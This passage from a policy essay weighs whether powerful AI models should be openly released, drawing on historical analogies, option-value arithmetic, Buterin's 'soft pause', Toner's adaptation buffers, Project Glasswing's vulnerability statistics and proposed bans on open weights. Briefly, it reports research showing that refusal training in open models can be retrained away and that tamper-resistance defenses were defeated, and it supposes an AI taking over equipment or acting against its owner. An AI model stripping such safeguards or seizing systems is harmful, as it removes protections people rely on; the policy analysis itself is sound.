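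The comparison isn't quite fair, because an actor can have a copy without using it well. Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive or if an organization has to change a lot to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require major organizational change, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but some established groups, such as the Provisional IRA, didn't adopt it because they already had methods and a structure that suited them. Newer groups adopted it more readily.

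By this account, open models may help attackers before they help defenders. A hospital has to approve the software, train its staff and make sure nothing breaks, while a lone criminal just has to download it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because organizations adapt slowly, but they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adapt. They also note that in the internet's early years, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites before defenses improved.

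Their more hopeful precedent is the automated bug-finder. For years, such programs have searched for software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly a tool for defenders. That took money and years of work, though, and the programs could not carry out a whole attack on their own.

### What the survivors can't tell us

Many technologies that people worried about spread and turned out fine, but most of them limited the harm one user could do. A bad person with a printing press can start a riot but can't kill a million people within days. The optimistic argument from history relies on these cases, which are much better evidence about technologies with such a limit than about ones without it.

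Governments also chose which technologies to let spread. They allowed cell phones but guarded enriched uranium and kept smallpox in two laboratories. The technologies that spread freely are therefore safer than average partly because governments restricted the others. None of the five cases shows what happens when anyone can have a weapon that kills millions. Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" would be as destructive as a nuclear bomb and spread as uncontrollably as encryption software, and history has no example of such a weapon.

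The historical record is also biased, because only survivors can write it. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026 would have been about 46 percent. At 3 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 10 percent. The absence of nuclear war makes the higher figure less likely but doesn't rule it out. Sagan compares the Cold War to walking across thin ice, where one safe crossing doesn't prove that others can cross safely.

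A clean record is harder to interpret if the disaster would have killed everyone, because anyone alive to look back would see a clean record. Some philosophers conclude that it is therefore no evidence of safety, which probably goes too far. If 500 worlds each had a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction and another 500 had a 3 percent risk, about 463 of the safer worlds and 48 of the more dangerous ones would remain after 77 years. Most survivors would live in safer worlds, so survival seems to be some evidence of safety. The objection is that this compares worlds we can't observe, while we have only one history and were bound to find ourselves alive in it.

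Near misses are useful evidence because survivors can study them whichever side is right. We learn more about the danger of nuclear accidents from the 1962 test tape incident than from decades without a nuclear war. The comparable evidence for AI is escapes, foiled attacks and failed attempts at misuse, provided companies and governments report them.

### Which precedent fits which capability

"AI" covers too many abilities for one analogy. Encryption is the closest analogy for private conversation, translation and ordinary advice. As with encryption, many people benefit, one user can't do catastrophic harm, and trying to restrict copies would probably fail while making honest people less secure.

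Models that can hack are more like drones. They are cheap, both sides can use them, and attackers adapt to each new defense. A clinic with old software is vulnerable in something like the way civilians in Kherson are. The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect, because a software fix can permanently remove a flaw, whereas nets can't stop every future drone.

Dynamite is a good precedent for AI-assisted violence with ordinary materials. AI might make such attacks more common, and the police response could do lasting damage to civil liberties, but society would survive each attack. For dangerous biology, the precedent is made-to-order DNA, where controls work best at the physical step that a model can't perform. The DNA case is also a reason not to wait for suppliers to agree among themselves.

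Nuclear weapons are a better analogy for the training of frontier models than for the models themselves. Training needs scarce equipment and a large organization, so governments can find the people who do it. The accidents Sagan describes are a good reason to worry about those organizations. The analogy no longer holds once someone publishes or steals the weights.

None of the five cases resembles AI that acts against its owner's wishes. The nearest precedent may be the worm that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released onto the internet in 1988. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but a design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled thousands of computers. Within days, researchers worked out how to stop it, partly because the worm could not change its methods in response.

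## Reversibility, and policies between control and release

Engineers could clean up the Morris worm because nearly everyone whose computer had it wanted to get rid of it, but people who download an AI model want to keep it. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists 410,074 downloads in a month, along with three retrained versions and 37 versions compressed to use less memory.

A decision is reversible if someone can later undo it without unreasonable difficulty. Withholding a model is reversible because the developer can publish it next year, although defenders can't recover the months they spent without it. Publishing is irreversible, so option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more, gives a developer a reason to wait even when publishing seems likely to do more good than harm.

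### Two mistakes that may be permanent

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, publishing it brings 2 units of benefit in the first year and 8 units afterwards. If it is dangerous, publishing it does 30 units of harm, whether it is published now or later. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units on average, which is better than never publishing. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait and publish it only if it is safe. That is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 units on average, so the option to wait adds 4.4 units compared with publishing now.

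Waiting is better than publishing at once only if someone uses the time to learn whether the model is dangerous. Waiting is worth 3.4 units if the tests catch half of dangerous models, but only 0.4, less than publishing at once, if nobody learns anything and the developer publishes anyway.

A seizure of power may be permanent too, and it could happen during the year of waiting. Suppose it would do 200 units of harm, and that publishing now would remove all of the danger. Waiting would then be a mistake if the chance of a seizure that year is above 2.2 percent. If publishing would remove only a tenth of the danger, which seems closer to the truth while the strongest models stay private, the threshold is 22 percent. The example slightly overstates the case for waiting, because a model that failed its tests would stay private and the chance of a seizure would continue in later years.

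When both mistakes may be permanent, the sensible first steps make neither more likely. Examples are repairing software, auditing developers for secret loyalties and buying government AI from several suppliers. Wider hosted access can come next, because a developer can withdraw it. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model should come last, if at all. But protection against a coup can't wait for clear evidence of a plot, because the plotters may control the evidence.

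Bostrom pointed out that keeping the option to publish later does nothing to reassure people who fear a monopoly. A law could require publication after a fixed period unless an independent body found a specific danger. This would commit the developer more firmly than a promise, but less firmly than publishing now.

### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority, so that they arrive first. He thinks protection and decentralization belong together because small communities can look after themselves where defense is easy. Where it is hard, he argues, people either fight until the strongest rules everyone or accept a permanent protector.

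For biology, he favors wastewater monitoring, cleaner indoor air, cheap virus detectors, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions. For computers, he wants secure hardware, programs isolated from one another, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that software behaves as intended. He also favors tools that help people judge information, such as prediction markets.

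Cleaner air shows how this could work without a powerful enforcer. Suppose filters cut the number of people each patient infects from four to two. If 60 percent of people then follow simple advice well enough not to pass the disease on, the number falls to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks even if the other 40 percent ignore the advice.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that building defenses might take decades, while superintelligence might arrive in about six years. The defenses would then come too late unless someone also slowed progress toward superintelligence. He responded with two forms of control.

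One policy between control and release is legal liability. Buterin would mainly hold users responsible, since they decide what an AI does, but many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider the companies that build models or offer them as a service. He suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give a power company, for example, a strong reason to secure its network. But he also likes the principle of a "tax" on control, under which people who keep control of what they build have to use some of that control for public purposes. Applied to AI, this could reward a developer for publishing a dangerous model, because the duties would fall on competitors who kept their models on their own servers.

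If liability proved too weak, Buterin would add a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each signature would work for every chip or for none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its own army. The requirement wouldn't apply to consumer devices.

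Nobody can recall published weights, but the soft pause would partly make up for that. GLM-5.3 would still exist, but few people, defenders included, could run it, because most of its users depend on industrial chips.

It would also give three organizations enormous power. Since the chips need all three signatures, any one body could stop them. If each had an independent 2 percent chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 6 percent. Buterin replies that merely having the ability to pause would do little harm, and that equal limits on everyone are safer than one country forcing limits on the rest. He admits that both measures are stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. His proposal would spread most technology widely but keep a central way to stop the computers, so it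 is a poor fit for people who want diffusion with no control at all.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Society can see at the frontier what many people will soon be able to do, and use that time to prepare. Relying on this buffer means giving up on keeping the capability scarce permanently, but it avoids the increasingly harsh enforcement needed to do so.

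For hacking, the buffer has been less than five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has similar skills, were due around August 28. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai had one in less than three.

Five months is long enough to fix a web browser but not to replace every old controller in a water plant or prepare a vaccine factory. Toner's approach is weakest where adaptation takes years. A supporter can reply that governments can start preparing before the buffer begins, since they can already see which capabilities are coming, and that better security against theft would lengthen the buffer. But a buffer is useful only if defenders know it has started. If a company keeps a new capability secret for three months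 and rivals match it after six, the public gets three months of warning instead of six.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic tried to use the buffer for hacking capabilities through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care.

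Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The developers fixed it. In a May update on the project, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

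Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had more trouble keeping up. The table combines May figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, with November figures from Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026). The figures cover flaws found by all of Anthropic's models.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
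| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled while the backlog tripled. At the average pace between those dates, about three fixes a day, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if nobody found another flaw. The true pace is probably faster, because projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But the count also includes fixes that many users haven't installed.

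Fixing flaws had become slower than finding them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to write fixes. Companies that repaired their own code did much better. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start therefore helps most if the developer also pays people to check reports and write fixes.

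The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the early results, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic can't describe an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, so it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. When it later reveals the flaw, outsiders can check that the description matches. The security company VulnCheck still found discrepancies in this record, and noted that Anthropic had updated it only twice, in bulk, which made some of its dates misleading.

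A more basic objection is that flaws found by AI may not stay secret. Software developers usually get about 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) argues that people should treat any flaw found by AI as already public, because somebody else can ask a similar model a similar question. Lang, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote this in April, when few people had anything like Mythos Preview. Secrecy still protected the hardest-to-find flaws then, but it protected them much less after August. Roughly two-thirds of the flaws in Anthropic's November count reached maintainers too late for the 90 days to end before GLM-5.3's weights were due.

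How long the defenders' head start lasted depends on what ended it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, about two months after Glasswing began. But Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking, so attackers didn't get the same abilities, and GLM-5.3 did far more to end the defenders' advantage. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a permanent program that gives security professionals three levels of hosted access.

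OpenAI also has three levels of access. According to CyberScoop, ordinary customers got GPT-5.5, security professionals could apply for a version that helps with work such as analyzing malware, and the most capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialized work under controlled conditions. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7 (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber*, 2026).

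OpenAI then used security companies to reach organizations that would never apply for access themselves. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that approved companies can use GPT-5.5 with expanded cyber access in the services they sell. A small clinic could benefit through its security provider without knowing how to use the model. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and the widely used download tool cURL, joined a related effort to turn findings into fixes.

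These programs give up equal access, and the companies choose who gets it. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the best tools, but Glasswing reached about 200 organizations. The best reply is that those 200 protect many others. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

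Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but that the model also more than doubled its predecessor's score at exploiting them, which Z.ai hadn't intended. Z.ai deserves some credit for noticing this and delaying the release.

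But two weeks is also about how long maintainers took, on average, to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. According to Blanco, Z.ai's public record listed 2,436 flaws found by its models on August 18, ten days before the weights were due, and Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of them. By Commey's formula, with the baseline speeds for defenders and adversaries, a two-week window succeeds about 9 percent of the time. Z.ai could have held the weights until its partners had fixed most of what they found, but it would have reached the market later.

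### Making open weights safer before release

A developer might avoid the choice between control and release by publishing a model that can't do the most dangerous things. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests isn't enough. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 in which people quickly and easily removed safeguards from open models.

Some researchers have tried to make models resist retraining. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that withstood thousands of retraining steps, each of which adjusts the weights based on some examples. Qi and colleagues then showed that small changes to the retraining could defeat such defenses. A defender has to anticipate every kind of retraining, because anyone with a copy of the model can keep trying new ones in private.

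Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has been harder to undo. In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI trained models of about 7 billion parameters on text filtered to remove the biology most useful for weapons. The models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text like that removed, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses had withstood.

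However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, such as scientific papers that an attacker pastes in. The attacker would have to find those papers and recognize which ones matter, which is a real obstacle for a beginner but a small one for an expert. The models were also more than a hundred times smaller than GLM-5.3, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

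Filtering seems much less promising against hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, and a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product. Filtering is a good condition to put on open models with extensive biology knowledge, provided that independent testers try to restore the missing knowledge before release. If they succeed, the developer can still retrain the model, whereas after release it can only publish a safer model alongside the dangerous one.

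### Sharing control of a few large projects

Control can also be divided without giving everyone a copy of the model. Several governments could own a frontier project together, as European countries jointly run the physics laboratory CERN, and require a majority to agree before anyone trained, used or published its strongest model. To help enforce the rule, the project could encrypt the weights and split the key into five parts, any three of which would unlock them.

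Suppose each of five members has a 10 percent chance of being willing to misuse the model. If one of them controls it alone, the risk is 10 percent. If misuse requires three of them to cooperate and their intentions are unrelated, the risk is about 0.9 percent. The benefit shrinks if the members are close allies who would become willing to misuse the model together. But a project that includes rivals may struggle to agree on anything.

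The host country could also ignore the rules and send soldiers to the data center. Splitting the computers among members would help, because no single host would have enough of them, but each new site would give thieves another target. In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company that worked for Urenco, a uranium enrichment business with British, Dutch and West German owners. Joint ownership had divided political control of the business, but it did not stop one employee from copying documents.

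Shared projects would lose much of the competition that leads companies to expose one another's mistakes, and they wouldn't help a dissident who needs a private model. A smaller shared project may be easier to start. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members could eventually take over work like Glasswing's. That would at least stop one company from choosing which hospitals and software projects got help first.

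### What a ban on open weights would take

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare in November 2026, discusses what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Much depends on which models the ban covers. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei says Anthropic has never wanted to ban open weights in general, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls for mandatory safety tests for every model instead of a ban on Chinese ones.

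A ban on models that fail a test is narrower, but it needs a good test. Officials would have to retrain each model as a malicious user would, because a model whose safeguards can be trained away in minutes shouldn't pass. The rules would also have to withstand legal challenges. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but thinks any licensing system should protect free speech either way.

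The US government could fairly easily stop an American company from publishing a new model, since it can locate and penalize the company. Controlling copies already in circulation is harder. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that people generally get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, and that American law can reach both. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs at least six H200 chips, which most users would have to rent.

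Enforcement would require cloud companies to know what their customers run, so honest customers would lose some privacy. A platform can recognize an exact copy of a banned file automatically, but retraining or compressing the model produces a different file. Some copies would also run outside the cloud. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 Flash takes up 160 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive desktop computer.

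The Atlantic Council raises further hard cases. An American company may run a Chinese model on its own servers, a startup may have improved such a model, and someone in Europe may host the improved version. A law would be easy to evade if it exempted modified models, but if it covered all of them it could apply to products that no longer have the dangerous ability.

MacCarthy replies that laws against guns and copyright infringement are worth having even though some people break them. Guns are a weak comparison, because a smuggler has to move each one while a model can be copied at almost no cost. Copyright is a better comparison, but a discouraging one, since piracy remains common. Still, MacCarthy is right that driving a model underground would deter most users.

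Whether that makes anyone safer depends on who gives up. Suppose a million people use a dangerous open model, and 100 of them want to do serious harm. If a ban deters 99 percent of every kind of user, one of those 100 remains. If half of the 100 persist instead, 50 remain, even though the ban has taken the model from nearly everyone else. A ban would work best against people who misuse AI because it is easy, and the case for control was also strongest for this group in Commey's comparison.

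Export controls have the same limits. A January 2025 American rule on exporting model weights exempted published weights, and the government began withdrawing the rule that May, according to Gomes. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes proposals to put Chinese AI companies on an American trade blacklist and to make American firms liable for hosting those companies' models. These measures could hurt the Chinese companies' business abroad, but couldn't stop them from posting weights on a Chinese website.

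An effective ban would therefore need cooperation from China, where the strongest open models come from. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. Uren reported that month that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions, and doubts that a government that values control so highly will tolerate easily misused models for long. MacCarthy would encourage cooperation by making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, and by limiting talks to specific shared dangers such as biological weapons.

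Even a ban that both governments enforced well would apply mainly to future models. It might keep the successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro off download sites, but people would keep their copies of GLM-5.3.
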